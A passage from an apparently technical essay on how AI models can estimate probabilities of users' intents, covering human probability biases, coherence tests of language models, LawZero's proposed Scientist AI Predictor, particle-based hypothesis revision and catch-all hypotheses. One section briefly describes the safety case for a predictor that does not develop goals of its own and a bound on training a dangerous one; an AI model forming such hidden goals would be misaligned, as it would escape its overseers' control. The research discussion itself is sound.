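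Their five studies found the effect for separate events and for continuous quantities. It was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis were still susceptible. They also argue that other explanations, such as a list reminding people of things they had forgotten, can't fully account for it.

The wording of a question can suggest a partition even without a list. In 2003, Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich asked about the chance that Sunday would be hotter than any other day of the coming week, which suggests two possibilities, and about the chance that the hottest day would be Sunday, which suggests seven. Answers leaned towards 1/2 for the first wording and 1/7 for the second. A later replication, *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, supported partition dependence overall but found that it varied more with context than expected.

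*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* describes a judgment as a mixture of support for the event and a prior belief in equal chances. For a list of n events, a simple version is

judged probability = (1 − λ) · q + λ / n,

where q is what the person would say without the pull and λ is its strength.

### Unpacking S1

Suppose an assistant judged intents the way people judge diagnoses. It could write S1 as one line, "formatting cleaned up", or as five lines: indentation, spacing, line length, quotation marks and other formatting.

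For support theory, let the supports be 55 for formatting as a single phrase, 30 for restructuring, 10 for deletion and 5 for anything else. These give the right probabilities. If the details raise the support for formatting to 80, the total becomes 125, and deletion gets a probability of 10/125 = .08. For partition dependence, let λ be .4.

| The user wants... | Right probability | Support theory, formatting spelled out | Partition dependence, formatting as one line | Partition dependence, formatting as five lines |
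|---|---|---|---|---|
| the formatting cleaned up | .55 | .64 | .43 | .58 |
| the logic restructured | .30 | .24 | .28 | .23 |
| unused functions deleted | .10 | .08 | .16 | .11 |
| anything else | .05 | .04 | .13 | .08 |

Under both theories, spelling out S1 moves probability towards formatting and away from deletion. Each column adds up to 1, so checking the total wouldn't reveal this. Extra paraphrases caused the same distortion in the original example, but it now occurs in the judge's own probabilities instead of in a later division.

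If λ were known, a program could undo the pull. For deletion on the four-line list, (.16 − .10) / .6 gives back .10. But λ would have to be estimated for each model and kind of request, since Fox and Clemen found that the bias varies with knowledge. Redelmeier and colleagues recommend comparing possibilities at similar levels of detail, which is easier than estimating λ. For example, an assistant that splits formatting into five lines should also split restructuring into its main varieties.

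These theories are about people, and a language model may not share their habits. But a model does receive descriptions rather than events, and Kim and Kang found that an alias gets a lower stated probability than the reference answer, which shows that the description can affect the probability a model states too.

### Early tests of language models

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, looked for human patterns in four models that are now old: GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two sizes of Llama 2. They used 24 pairs of events, half about English weather and half about politics. In separate prompts they asked for the probability of each event and of combinations such as "A and B" and "A or B", and then combined the answers into expressions that should equal zero. One of these is

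P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B).

The answers deviated from zero much as people's do. Expressions with equal numbers of added and subtracted terms averaged close to zero. Those with one more added term than subtracted terms, like the one above, were too high, and those with two more were higher still.

A pull towards .5 would explain the pattern. In the "Bayesian Sampler" model, which Zhu and Griffiths favour, a judge mentally samples an event N times and combines the result with a prior belief centred on .5. The average judgment is

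N/(N + 2β) · q + β/(N + 2β),

where q is the underlying probability and β is the strength of the prior. With N = 8 and β = 1, this is .8q + .1. Every term in the expression above picks up an extra .1, two of them are added and one is subtracted, so the total is .1 instead of 0. The formula is the same as the one for partition dependence with two possibilities and λ = .2. It would raise the probability of deletion from .10 to .18 and hardly change the .55 for formatting.

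Zhu and Griffiths note that their results don't favour this account over a rival based on random noise. A judge who always answered .5 would also produce deviations of this kind. The larger models deviated less than the smaller ones, but none was fully coherent.

### Coherence in 2026

The questions in that study stated the events directly. An assistant has the harder task of reasoning through something it can't observe, such as what the user has in mind. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tested seven recent models on problems of this kind.

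In one problem, three sources have reported on whether a textile plant will close. Each source is either careful or careless, and the model is given each one's past accuracy. In separate prompts, Potash asks for the probability that the plant will close, the probabilities that a certain newspaper is careful and that it is careless, and the probability of closure under each of those two conditions. The correct probabilities are .307 for closure, .258 for the newspaper being careful, .742 for it being careless, .114 for closure if it is careful, and .374 for closure if it is careless. These are consistent because .258 × .114 + .742 × .374 = .307.

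Potash compares the model's direct answer with the answer that its other numbers imply:

r = log-odds(direct answer) − log-odds(implied answer),

where the log-odds of p are log(p / (1 − p)). The difference r is the residual. A model that said .35 directly, with everything else right, would have a residual of about .20. Near a probability of .5, a residual of .1 is about 2.5 percentage points.

A residual can arise because a model's answers change whenever the wording does, or because its judgments conflict under any wording. To separate these, Potash asked some questions in three wordings, such as "What is the probability that..." and "How likely is it that...". If the residual varies between wordings with variance σ², an average over three wordings still contains σ²/3 of noise. Potash therefore subtracts that amount:

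(persistent incoherence)² = average of (mean residual over the three wordings)² − σ²/3.

All the figures here are in log-odds:

| Model | Mean size of residual | Rewording noise | Persistent incoherence | Mean error of the direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | .08 | .16 | .08 | .34 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | .12 | .34 | .00 | .38 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | .15 | .30 | .27 | .37 |
| Grok 4.7 | .21 | .51 | .21 | .47 |
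| Gemini 3.8 Flash | .26 | .50 | .28 | .73 |
| GLM 5.3 | .26 | .53 | .11 | .41 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | .37 | .64 | .35 | .50 |

The two most coherent models had mean residuals below 2 percentage points. GLM and Gemini had equal mean residuals for different reasons. GLM's residuals came mostly from answers that varied with the wording, so averaging over several prompts would reduce them. Most of Gemini's conflicts persisted across wordings, and averaging would not remove those. The estimates of persistent incoherence are rough because they come from only 83 cases. Their 95% intervals exclude zero for GPT-6.1 Sol, DeepSeek, Gemini and Haiku, but not for the other three models.

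The persistent part varied from problem to problem and had little consistent direction, so a fixed correction wouldn't remove it. Longer reasoning didn't seem to help either. The two most coherent models used about 400 to 500 tokens of reasoning per answer, while DeepSeek used nearly 17,000. When Potash compared different wordings of the same question, the wording that drew more reasoning didn't produce more coherent answers.

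All seven models did well on fully specified calculations with one hidden variable. They had the most trouble when the evidence was verbal ("most sources are careful") and the claim combined several linked parts. On those problems, the mean residual reached .64 for Gemini and .80 for Haiku. Guesses about users are more like these harder problems than like the calculations.

Simple checks would have missed nearly all of this, because the models' probabilities for the hidden possibilities typically added up to within .02 of 1, even though each came from a separate prompt. These models were much more consistent than the open models whose separate ratings of four exam options added up to nearly 400%, although Potash's questions made the alternatives much clearer.

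### Using incoherence to find errors

Potash also knew the right answers, and found that larger residuals were associated with larger errors in every model (rank correlations of .40 to .62). When the residual was above .5, the direct answer's average error was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large as when the residual was at most .1. But this comparison rests on only two incoherent cases for GPT-6.1 Sol and four for Claude Opus 5.5.

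Part of the link between the residual and error is automatic, because direct and implied answers that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. The residual is still useful, since an assistant can calculate it without knowing the truth. DINCO relies on a similar idea when it treats high confidence in rival claims as a sign of doubt.

For the user with the untidy script, the direct answer of .70 and the implied answer of .50 differ by .85 in log-odds. Potash's results make that gap a good reason to distrust the .70, but a weaker reason to switch to .50. In the cases where each model was most incoherent, the implied answer was closer to the truth than the direct answer 64% of the time for Gemini and 28% of the time for Haiku. Over all cases, the implied answer was closer less than half the time for every model. A designer would have to find out which answer to trust for the model they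 are using.

### Training a predictor to be consistent

None of these models was trained specifically to be consistent in this way. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wants to build a system that is. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* describes the system's central part, the Predictor, as a network that takes a statement in ordinary language and returns the probability that it is true. The main motive is safety, because a system that only estimates probabilities and never learns from the effects of its answers should be less likely to develop goals of its own.

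Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, give the formal version. The Predictor should approximate the posterior

P(y | x, D),

which is the probability of statement y given context x and a dataset D, starting from a broad prior over possible causal explanations of the world.

Ordinary text is a poor dataset for this because much of it is false or isn't a claim at all. A process called contextualization therefore sorts records into facts and communication acts. Direct measurements, proven results and the outputs of executed code count as facts. Everything else becomes a communication act, which records that a certain person wrote certain words at a certain time and can be true even when those words are false.

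"The user wrote 'tidy up this script'" is a communication act. "The user wants the formatting cleaned up" is a factual hypothesis that might explain it, and the Predictor would have to estimate its probability. Language models blur this distinction because they learn what people write. In the forum example, 10% of users wanted functions deleted, but deletion made up 31% of the posted explanations. Bengio and colleagues include variables that represent which statements end up in the dataset, so an exact posterior could in principle account for some users explaining themselves more often than others.

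### How the consistency training would work

The Predictor can answer a question directly or use a second component, the Explainer, which proposes relevant statements that nobody has observed. The Predictor estimates how likely these statements are and what would follow if they were true, and the system averages the results. The two routes agree for the exact posterior, by the law of total probability, so Potash's residual measures how far a model is from this ideal. When the data show that somebody made a claim, the Explainer must include among its proposals the statement that the claim is true. This trains the Predictor to estimate whether claims are true even where the dataset contains few confirmed facts.

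Bengio and colleagues don't give a formula for the training objective. They require it to be zero for the exact posterior and positive for any other set of answers, and they expect it to penalise explanations whose probabilities are inconsistent. The objective also has to tie the probabilities to the data, since many wrong sets of answers are perfectly consistent. Bengio and colleagues accept that a real Predictor will never be exactly consistent over so many statements.

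### What Bengio and colleagues prove

One proposition is that confident errors become rare with enough training. With a tolerance of .1, for instance, a confident error is an answer above .95 when the posterior is below .90. The proof is short because it assumes that the Predictor converges to the posterior on the questions people will ask, and whether it does is most of what one would want to know. Another result is for observable statements whose truth follows from the data, which usually excludes statements about what a user privately wants. It also assumes unlimited data and computing power.

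They also prove that the exact posterior has no built-in preference between future outcomes that the prior treats alike. Their main safety theorem says that the chance of training a dangerous Predictor is at most

C · R,

where R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among untrained ones with similar scores on the training objective, and C is the most by which training can multiply that share. The theorem follows easily once such a C exists. Whether the bound is small depends on informal arguments that dangerous Predictors are rare and that training has no reason to seek them out. Bengio and colleagues report no experiments, so the design is a detailed proposal that nobody has yet shown to work.

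### Ambiguous and vague statements

A valid statement in this framework has to be true or false. "Red is the best color" doesn't qualify, but it can be reworded as "Yoshua prefers the color red over others". S4 ("the user wants the code made simpler") would need similar rewording, perhaps to "the user would call this edit a simplification". The new wording is more definite, but it also changes the hypothesis.

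If a statement is ambiguous, the Predictor's answer should reflect its uncertainty about the meaning, so that it doesn't confidently rule out the intended reading. Suppose that in the earlier example, "the user wants the functions sorted", the alphabetical reading has probability .7 and the repair reading has probability .3. If the statement would be true with probability .2 under the first reading and .9 under the second, the answer should be .7 × .2 + .3 × .9 = .41. An Explainer could also list the readings separately, which would be more useful to an assistant deciding what to ask.

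Bengio and colleagues assume that enough data and computing power will produce this behaviour. They argue that a statement's relations to paraphrases, translations, contradictions and measurements fix its meaning, so a Predictor that gave it a strange meaning would explain the data badly. In a talk the year before, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) said he couldn't completely rule out the problem of drifting meanings, and suggested tests that compare the Predictor's interpretations with those of an ordinary language model. This is a serious gap for an assistant, because consistent probabilities are little use if "formatting" has come to mean something else.

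### Coherent but wrong

Zhu and Griffiths cite a proof that for any incoherent set of probabilities there is a coherent set that is closer to the truth. But a coherent set can still be badly wrong, like the earlier set that gave deletion a probability of .90.

In Potash's results, even when GPT-6.1 Sol's direct and implied answers were within .1 of each other, its direct answers were off by .25 on average, or about 6 percentage points near a probability of .5. Some of this error comes from problems in which the model had to guess what number a word like "usually" meant, the same kind of guess an assistant has to make when it reads a vague request.

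## Proposing, weighting and revising hypotheses

Instead of asking a model outright how probable a hypothesis is, an assistant can calculate the probability from two other judgements: how plausible the hypothesis was beforehand, and how well it explains what the user has said. Bayes' rule combines them:

P(h | e) = P(h) · P(e | h) / Σ P(h′) · P(e | h′),

where h is a hypothesis, e is the new evidence, and the sum runs over the whole list. P(h) is the prior, P(e | h) is the likelihood and the result is the posterior. Suppose the user who asked for a tidy script adds "it's hard to follow".

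| Intent cell | Prior | Likelihood of the remark | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting, no particular style | .30 | .10 | .030 | .20 |
| Formatting in the team's style | .25 | .06 | .015 | .10 |
| Logic restructured | .30 | .30 | .090 | .60 |
| Unused functions deleted | .10 | .10 | .010 | .07 |
| Anything else | .05 | .10 | .005 | .03 |

Unlike S1 to S5, these cells exclude each other, so dividing each product by the total, .15, is legitimate.

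A language model can supply up to three parts of this calculation: the list of hypotheses, the priors and the likelihoods. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying et al., 2024) describes CLIPS, a system in which the language model supplies only the likelihoods. A person in a simulated maze or house says something like "Can you pass me the red key?", and CLIPS has to infer their goal. The designers list every goal in advance and give them all the same prior. For each goal, a planner works out what the person would do, and a language model estimates how likely somebody with that plan is to say those words. The designers chose base models because these give more spread-out probabilities.

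CLIPS never uses its own actions as evidence about the person. Otherwise, it might infer from its own inaction so far that the person's goal needs no help.

Most systems propose a few goals at a time instead of listing them all in advance. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues, 2024) does this for a game in which an observer guesses the word that somebody is spelling with lettered blocks. The program suggests words related to what the person has built so far, then discards words that would make the person's moves irrational. It was about as accurate as exact inference over hundreds of words, with a fraction of the computation. When the early letters were misleading, it made mistakes similar to those people make.

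For a typed request, the likelihood has to reflect how people with different goals express themselves. An early version of GOOD ("Goals from Open-ended Dialogue"), the assistant in the earlier cake-shopping example, uses role-play for this (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025, *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*). A model plays a person with a given goal, and the program adds up the log probabilities the model assigns to the words the user wrote. Every goal is scored on the same words, so a message's length alone doesn't favour any goal. But small errors multiply across tokens, so if the model makes each of 50 tokens 5% too probable under one goal, that goal's likelihood ends up about 11 times too high.

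In a test with 20 candidate goals, the goal with the highest likelihood was right 94.4% of the time. But the "message" was the text of the right answer to a multiple-choice question, and the right goals were paraphrases of that text. The result shows that a model can match paraphrases, which is much easier than working out what an ambiguous request means.

### Sequential Monte Carlo with sentences

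Sequential Monte Carlo keeps a small set of particles and updates them as evidence arrives. Piriyakulkij, Langenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Doing Experiments and Revising Rules with Natural Language and Probabilistic Reasoning*, adapted it so that each particle is a sentence. One of their tests was the game Zendo, where a player has to discover a hidden rule about coloured blocks, such as "there's a small blue". The player builds arrangements and learns whether each one follows the rule. After every result, their program does the following:

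1. It finds the particles that explain the results worst and asks GPT-4 Turbo to revise them. For example, "there must be a blue block" became "there must be a blue block touching a red block".
2. It pools the old and new sentences and draws particles from the pool at random.
3. It gives each particle a weight.
4. It resamples, drawing a new set of particles with chances proportional to the weights. Good particles then appear several times and poor ones disappear.

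The weight of a new particle h′ is

w(h′) = A(h′) / q(h′), where A(h′) = (1/n) Σ wᵢ · γ′(h′) · r(hᵢ | h′) / γ(hᵢ).

Here q(h′) is the probability of drawing h′, and the sum runs over the n old particles hᵢ with weights wᵢ. γ is the prior times the likelihood of the earlier results, and γ′ also includes the likelihood of the new result. r is an imagined probability of going back from the new sentence to the old one. The program uses the same r for every sentence up to a maximum length, so the sum is the same for every new particle except for the factor γ′(h′). The weight is therefore proportional to γ′(h′) / q(h′).

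Dividing by q stops the program from favouring sentences it draws often, because a sentence twice as likely to be drawn as another counts half as much each time. The 2024 paper proves that the weights are right on average before rescaling, but this holds only if every possible sentence can be drawn. The program draws only from its pool, so a rule that GPT-4 Turbo never suggests gets no probability, however well it would explain the results.

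In Zendo, a rule's prior is proportional to 1 / (number of words)². To compute the likelihood, the program has GPT-3.5 translate each rule into code, then runs the code on the blocks. After seven experiments per game, this method scored 6.55 out of 8 on predictions about new arrangements. A method that generated and refined rules from all the results at once scored 6.18, people scored 5.26, and a language model playing directly scored 4.60.

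In *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code*, Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues (2026) represent each hypothesis, or particle, as a sentence paired with Python code. The sentence determines the prior and the code determines the likelihood. They mainly wanted to model how people learn. On 250 rules for transforming lists of numbers, their method matched people's accuracy more closely with five proposals than a purpose-built system that tried up to 500,000 programs.

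Their model also reproduces the effect of order on people's guesses. People who see 30, 31 and 33 tend to guess "numbers around 30", and they keep that guess even when 24, 21, 36 and 39 follow, which suggest multiples of three. If 31 comes near the end instead, they settle on multiples of three and ignore it. Exact use of Bayes' rule would give the same answer in either order, but the model's answer depends on the order because early particles influence which new ones the language model suggests. People anchor more strongly when they are distracted, and the model reproduces this when it uses 20 particles instead of 70. An assistant with only a few particles could similarly get stuck on its first reading of a request.

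Two other features don't carry over to intents. No code can calculate how likely a person who wants clean formatting is to write "tidy up", so for a shopping assistant that chooses from a fixed list of products, Piriyakulkij and colleagues ask a language model for the likelihood. The Zendo prior, which is based on word count, is also unsuitable. S2 ("the user wants the layout tidied") means the same thing as S1 ("the user wants the formatting cleaned up"), but the prior would make S2 1.36 times as probable because it is one word shorter. It would be better to take an assistant's priors from past requests.

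### The Verbalized Particle Posterior

*Verbalized Particle Posterior* (VPP; Zhang, Lian and Li, 2026) applies particles to a more general task, predicting a label or number from some input. Each particle is a full description, in English, of how to make the prediction. A language model applies each description to examples and rewrites the ones that do badly.

One version uses Metropolis–Hastings, a standard method that proposes a change to a hypothesis and then accepts or rejects it. The full rule accepts a change from θ to θ′ with probability

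α = min(1, [P(D | θ′) · P(θ′)] / [P(D | θ) · P(θ)] × q(θ | θ′) / q(θ′ | θ)),

where D is the data and q(θ′ | θ) is the probability of proposing θ′ from θ. VPP uses only

α = min(1, P(batch | θ′) / P(batch | θ)),

where the batch is a set of ten examples. For labelling tasks, each right prediction contributes a factor of .95 to the likelihood and each wrong one .05. A rewrite that gets one more example wrong therefore has a .05/.95 = 5.3% chance of acceptance.

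The shorter rule leaves out the priors and the proposal probabilities, because Zhang and colleagues have no practical way to calculate how likely the language model was to write a given description. Without these terms, the method is no longer guaranteed to converge to the posterior. Suppose that formatting and restructuring are equally probable given all the evidence, and that the language model changes "formatting" to "restructuring" in 80% of its attempts, but "restructuring" to "formatting" in only 20%. The full rule would accept every change to formatting and a quarter of those to restructuring, so the particle would spend half its time on each. The shorter rule accepts every change, so the particle spends 80% of its time on restructuring, only because the language model proposes that change more often.

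Zhang and colleagues describe the result as close to the posterior but not exact, and they don't give a limit on the difference. Each decision also uses only ten of the 100 training examples.

The other version of VPP uses sequential Monte Carlo, with weights

w ∝ exp(log P(latest 40 examples | θ) / β).

The number β falls from 10 to 1 during training, so one extra mistake divides a particle's weight by about 1.3 at the start and by 19 at the end. The smaller penalty at the start keeps the program from settling on one description too early.

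The results are most striking on sum-parity, a task in which the model must discover that the label depends on whether four numbers have an even sum. The sequential Monte Carlo version reached 100% accuracy in all three trials. An equal-weight vote among five separate runs of an older method averaged 67.2%, because runs with a wrong rule outvoted those with the right one. In one trial, the five runs had accuracies of 100%, 48%, 0%, 45% and 62%, and the vote was right 60% of the time.

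This is good evidence for weighting hypotheses by how well they fit the data, but weaker evidence for the rest of the method. The best of the five runs also reached 100% in every trial. Zhang and colleagues chose that run by its score on the test questions, which a real user could not do. They don't report the result of choosing by training score. That would be a fairer alternative, and much faster than the full method, which takes about 15 times as long as a single run.

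The results for the Metropolis–Hastings version are also unstable. With ten particles, its accuracy on sum-parity was 90.6% in the main results, 97.2% in a test of the rejection step and 75.6% in a test of the number of particles. Without rejection, accuracy was 75.0%. Rejecting bad rewrites therefore seems to add between 0.6 and 22.2 points, depending on which of the three figures one uses.

None of these tests checks whether the weights are calibrated, and there is reason to doubt that they are, even in the version that did best. In the published pseudocode, the language model rewrites every description once more after the program calculates the last weights, so each final weight was calculated for an earlier wording of its particle.

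### When repeats are wrong and when they are right

On sum-parity, one final set of ten particles consisted of four paraphrases of the right rule, and the largest weight on any particle was .111. That is far below the probability of the rule, which is the sum of the weights of its paraphrases.

Adding the probabilities of sentences that mean the same thing gives the right total only if the weights account for the repetition. Suppose an assistant lists four possible intents, two of which are the same formatting intent in different words. A model gives each formatting sentence its correct probability of .55 and gives deletion .10, and the four scores add up to 1.55. Dividing each score by 1.55 to make them sum to 1 gives the two formatting sentences a combined probability of 1.10 / 1.55 = .71 and lowers deletion to .10 / 1.55 = .065.

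Now suppose the program draws 100 particles in proportion to the posterior and gives them equal weights. About 55 of them will be about formatting, and here the repeats are correct because the number of copies represents the probability. Removing the duplicates and keeping equal weights would give each of the four intents a probability of .25, which is far too high for deletion.

A program that draws in proportion to the posterior and then also weights each particle by its posterior uses the same probabilities twice. Each intent's share becomes proportional to its probability squared:

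| The user wants... | Right probability | Formatting listed twice, each scored .55 | Drawn in proportion, equal weights | Drawn in proportion, then weighted again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the formatting cleaned up | .55 | .71 | .55 | .75 |
| the logic restructured | .30 | .19 | .30 | .22 |
| unused functions deleted | .10 | .065 | .10 | .025 |
| anything else | .05 | .03 | .05 | .006 |

VPP's sequential Monte Carlo version can have a similar problem. When it resamples, it copies particles that fit the latest 40 examples. At the next step it calculates new weights from 40 examples, usually including 30 of the same ones. Those 30 are then counted twice, which tends to make the weights too extreme.

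An assistant can easily count the same evidence twice. If it samples guesses from a model given the user's message, each guess's share of the samples already reflects that message, so the assistant should not also weight the guesses by how well they explain it. It can weight them by how likely each one makes the next message, which the model did not have when it generated the guesses.

Dividing by q, as the Zendo program does, solves the problem for exact repeats but not for paraphrases. The pool holds only one copy of each string, but two wordings of the same rule stay separate, and each gets its own prior. An idea with many short wordings therefore gets extra prior probability. For intents, it is safest to sort the sentences into cells first, as the earlier section on paraphrases describes, and then give each cell one prior and one likelihood.

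### Goals that change during a conversation

Unlike the methods described so far, which look for one fixed answer, GOOD allows for goals that change. It builds on the assistance game, a formal model in which a machine helps a person without knowing the person's goal. Standard versions assume a fixed goal from a known list. Ma and colleagues define "open-universe" assistance games, in which the person has a set of goals that can grow, shrink and change. The machine's reward is the number of current goals it satisfies.

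*Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) handles changing goals with a particle filter, a form of sequential Monte Carlo for quantities that change over time. Each particle is a guess at a person's goal, and a robot updates the particles as it watches what the person does. In a standard particle filter, a "transition model" describes how the hidden quantity changes, but here it also generates the next set of guesses. An assistant should separate changes in the user's goal from changes in its own guesses. If a user has moved on from formatting to restructuring, their earlier messages provide little evidence about the new goal. But if they wanted restructuring all along and the assistant has only just thought of it, those messages are still good evidence and the assistant should reread them.

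The revised version of GOOD, from 2026, no longer calculates likelihoods. A language model proposes several sets of goals, and the program makes pairs of them compete. For each pair, the model judges which set is more likely given the conversation. The winner gets two win points and the loser two loss points. If both seem likely, each gets one win point, and if both seem unlikely, each gets one loss point. The program then describes each set's "true" win rate with a Beta distribution, a standard way of expressing uncertainty about a rate:

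α = wins + 1, β = losses + 1

mean = α / (α + β)

variance = αβ / [(α + β)² (α + β + 1)].

The assistant may act on a set of goals if the mean is at least .85 and the variance is at most .02. The prompt also lists the sets that don't meet both conditions, so the assistant can ask about them.

A mean of .85 looks like a probability of .85, but it isn't one. Suppose every pair among four intents meets once and the model always picks the more probable intent:

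| The user wants... | Probability | Win points | Loss points | Beta mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the formatting cleaned up | .55 | 6 | 0 | .875 |
| the logic restructured | .30 | 4 | 2 | .625 |
| unused functions deleted | .10 | 2 | 4 | .375 |
| anything else | .05 | 0 | 6 | .125 |

The means add up to 2. If every pair is compared once without ties, they always add up to half the number of hypotheses. Formatting has a mean of .875 and a variance of .012, so the assistant may act on it, although it would be wrong 45% of the time. Like the chess-style scores described earlier, these means reflect only the order of the intents.

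Ties can put two rival intents over the threshold together. If the model judges both formatting and restructuring likely, each ends up with five win points and no loss points, which gives a mean of .857 and a variance of .015. GOOD allows several sets to pass because a shopper can have several goals at once, but a designer whose hypotheses exclude each other can't use these means as probabilities, because they add up to more than 1.

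The variance is also misleading, because it shrinks as the program runs more contests, even if the user has said nothing new, and because the two-point scoring counts each clear win as two separate trials. The contests would be more informative if the model estimated how many times more likely one intent was than the other. The ratios .55 to .30, .30 to .10 and .10 to .05 are enough to recover all four probabilities.

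The contests did well at simple ranking. Ma and colleagues took 30 multiple-choice questions and wrote four paraphrases of each of the five options. The contests put a paraphrase of the right option first every time, while asking a model for the most likely goal or for a whole distribution succeeded 56% to 63% of the time. When a model had to generate the candidates itself, so that the right answer might be missing, the contests succeeded 33% of the time, no better than the other methods. In that test, the quality of the proposals mattered more than how they were ranked.

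They also tested the whole system on grocery shopping, household tasks in a simulator and two kinds of programming, with language models playing the users and scoring the results. In each area, at least one version of GOOD did as well as or better than assistants that used only the conversation or a summary of it. But they tested seven versions of GOOD and only one of each alternative, which gave GOOD more chances to score well. GOOD scored much higher for interpretability, which is unsurprising because the scoring explicitly penalised systems that don't display their goals.

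Human raters found the 2025 version significantly better than one that replaced the Bayesian calculation with direct prompts, but not significantly better than one that kept no list of goals. An explicit list may therefore be more useful for showing the user what the assistant has inferred than for improving its actions.

### Intents that are not on the list

Ranking or weighting hypotheses can't recover an intent that nobody proposed. In 1970 the philosopher and physicist Abner Shimony argued that a Bayesian reasoner should keep some probability for a catch-all, like the "anything else" cell in the tidy-script example. The catch-all's likelihood is difficult to assign because it is unclear how likely someone who wants "something else" is to say "it's hard to follow", whereas we can judge this for someone who wants clean formatting.

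The 2025 version of GOOD adds an "Unspecified Goal" to the named goals, for which the model role-plays as a person without being told what they want. If this fits the user's words better than any named goal does, the program proposes new goals. Suppose the named goals are "I want cocoa" and "I want noodles", and the user asks for something refreshing. A person with no stated goal is more likely to say that than a person who wants cocoa or noodles, so the program proposes new goals. Including the Unspecified Goal in the paraphrase test lowered accuracy only from 94.4% to 93.2%.

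However, a person with no stated goal could want anything, including the things on the list. The model is estimating P(e), the overall probability of the message, and not the probability of the message given that no listed goal is right. The law of total probability gives the second quantity:

P(catch-all) · P(e | catch-all) = P(e) − Σ P(h) · P(e | h), summed over the named hypotheses.

Suppose the user adds "it takes forever to run", and this message has a likelihood of .001 under formatting, .01 under restructuring and .005 under deletion, with an overall probability of .008. The named intents account for .55 × .001 + .30 × .01 + .10 × .005 = .00405 of that. The remaining .00395 belongs to the catch-all, so its posterior is .00395 / .008 = .49. The user probably has a goal the assistant hasn't listed, such as a faster script. But the rule in GOOD would not trigger a search for new goals,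 because .008 is lower than the .01 for restructuring. Using .008 as the catch-all's likelihood in Bayes' rule would give it a posterior of only .09.

The subtraction is unreliable in practice, because the model's estimates may be incoherent and the result could be negative. A large remainder is still a better reason to look for new hypotheses than a comparison with the single best hypothesis.

Statisticians have another approach, which began with the problem of estimating how many species a naturalist has not yet seen. The Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, is

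probability that the next observation is something new ≈ f₁ / n,

where f₁ is the number of categories seen exactly once in n observations. In the earlier example of ten samples, six were about formatting, three about restructuring and one about deletion. Only deletion appeared once, so the chance that the next sample names a new intent is about 1/10. Plain shares would put it at zero.

*Nonparametric Inference on Unlabeled Histograms* (Ma and Yang, 2025) shows that observed shares can be poor estimates of probabilities. In butterfly counts from the 1940s, 118 species appeared only once and 74 twice. A statistical test clearly rejects the model that uses each species' share of the count as its probability. The paper's own model, which ignores the species' names and estimates how many species have each level of rarity, fits the counts well.

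*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* applies these ideas to semantic classes. Under a simple assumption about how quickly classes become rarer, ten samples will probably miss at least one class if there are more than four. Semantic entropy calculated from the observed shares is then too low. One correction, by Anne Chao and Tsung-Jen Shen, multiplies each share by the estimated coverage, C = 1 − f₁/n, and gives extra weight to classes that a sample could easily have missed:

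H = −Σ C·pᵢ · log(C·pᵢ) / [1 − (1 − C·pᵢ)ⁿ].

For the ten samples, this raises the entropy from 1.30 bits to 1.53.

The correction breaks down if every sample falls in a different class, because C is then zero. It also cannot detect missing classes if no class appears exactly once. The paper's "hybrid" version avoids both problems by also estimating the number of classes from the similarities between answers. In all 20 combinations of models and question sets, its ten-sample estimate was the closest to the entropy measured with 100 samples. On a set of biomedical questions, it cut the average squared error by at least half. The 100-sample entropy is itself an estimate, since 100 samples can miss classes too.

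All of this estimates what the model might say next. If the model would never suggest that the script should run faster, its samples won't show that the idea is missing. A designer could instead apply the Good–Turing estimate to users. Suppose a company has records of 200 past requests for tidying with confirmed intents, and eight of those intents occurred only once. The chance that the next user wants something not in the records is then about 8/200 = .04, provided that new users resemble the old ones. That would be a reasonable prior for the catch-all if the assistant's list covers everything in the records.

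### Making room for a new hypothesis

When an assistant thinks of a new intent, it has to take the probability from somewhere. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for this in 2013, called reverse Bayesianism. As *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) states it, the ratio between the probabilities of any two old events E and F must stay the same:

P_new(E) / P_new(F) = P_old(E) / P_old(F).

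If the list has a catch-all, the simplest method is to take the new hypothesis's probability from it. If the catch-all has .05, an assistant that thinks of "the user wants the script to run faster" could give this hypothesis .03, leave .02 in the catch-all and keep the other numbers unchanged. *Unforeseen Evidence* similarly uses an event to represent what the reasoner doesn't yet understand, and each discovery divides that event further.

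Sometimes the reserve is too small. If speed deserves .15 and the catch-all should stay at .05, the named intents have to shrink from a total of .95 to .80. Reverse Bayesianism requires them to shrink by the same factor, so formatting falls to .46, restructuring to .25 and deletion to .08. *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024) applies the same rule to a person who samples objects and comes across a new kind. It also notes that the original theory didn't cover people's beliefs about whether they will discover something new, and that Karni and Vierø added these in later work. An assistant needs such beliefs to size its catch-all.

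The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson object that a new possibility can change how plausible the old ones are relative to each other. In one example, somebody sees their partner go into a friend's house and suspects an affair. Another friend then suggests that the two may be planning a surprise party. This also makes it seem more plausible, relative to an affair, that the two are just good friends.

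The same thing can happen to an assistant. Suppose the user writes "tidy up this script, I can never find anything in it". The assistant reasons that unused functions would make things hard to find, and gives the remark a likelihood of .10 under deletion and .02 under every other hypothesis. Then it realises that "restructured" could include grouping related functions. It thinks a third of users who want restructuring want this kind of grouping, and that these users would make the remark with probability .14. The likelihood of the remark under restructuring as a whole therefore rises from .02 to .06.

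| The user wants... | Prior | Posterior before the idea | Posterior after the idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| the formatting cleaned up | .55 | .39 | .275 |
| the logic restructured | .30 | .21 | .45 |
| unused functions deleted | .10 | .36 | .25 |
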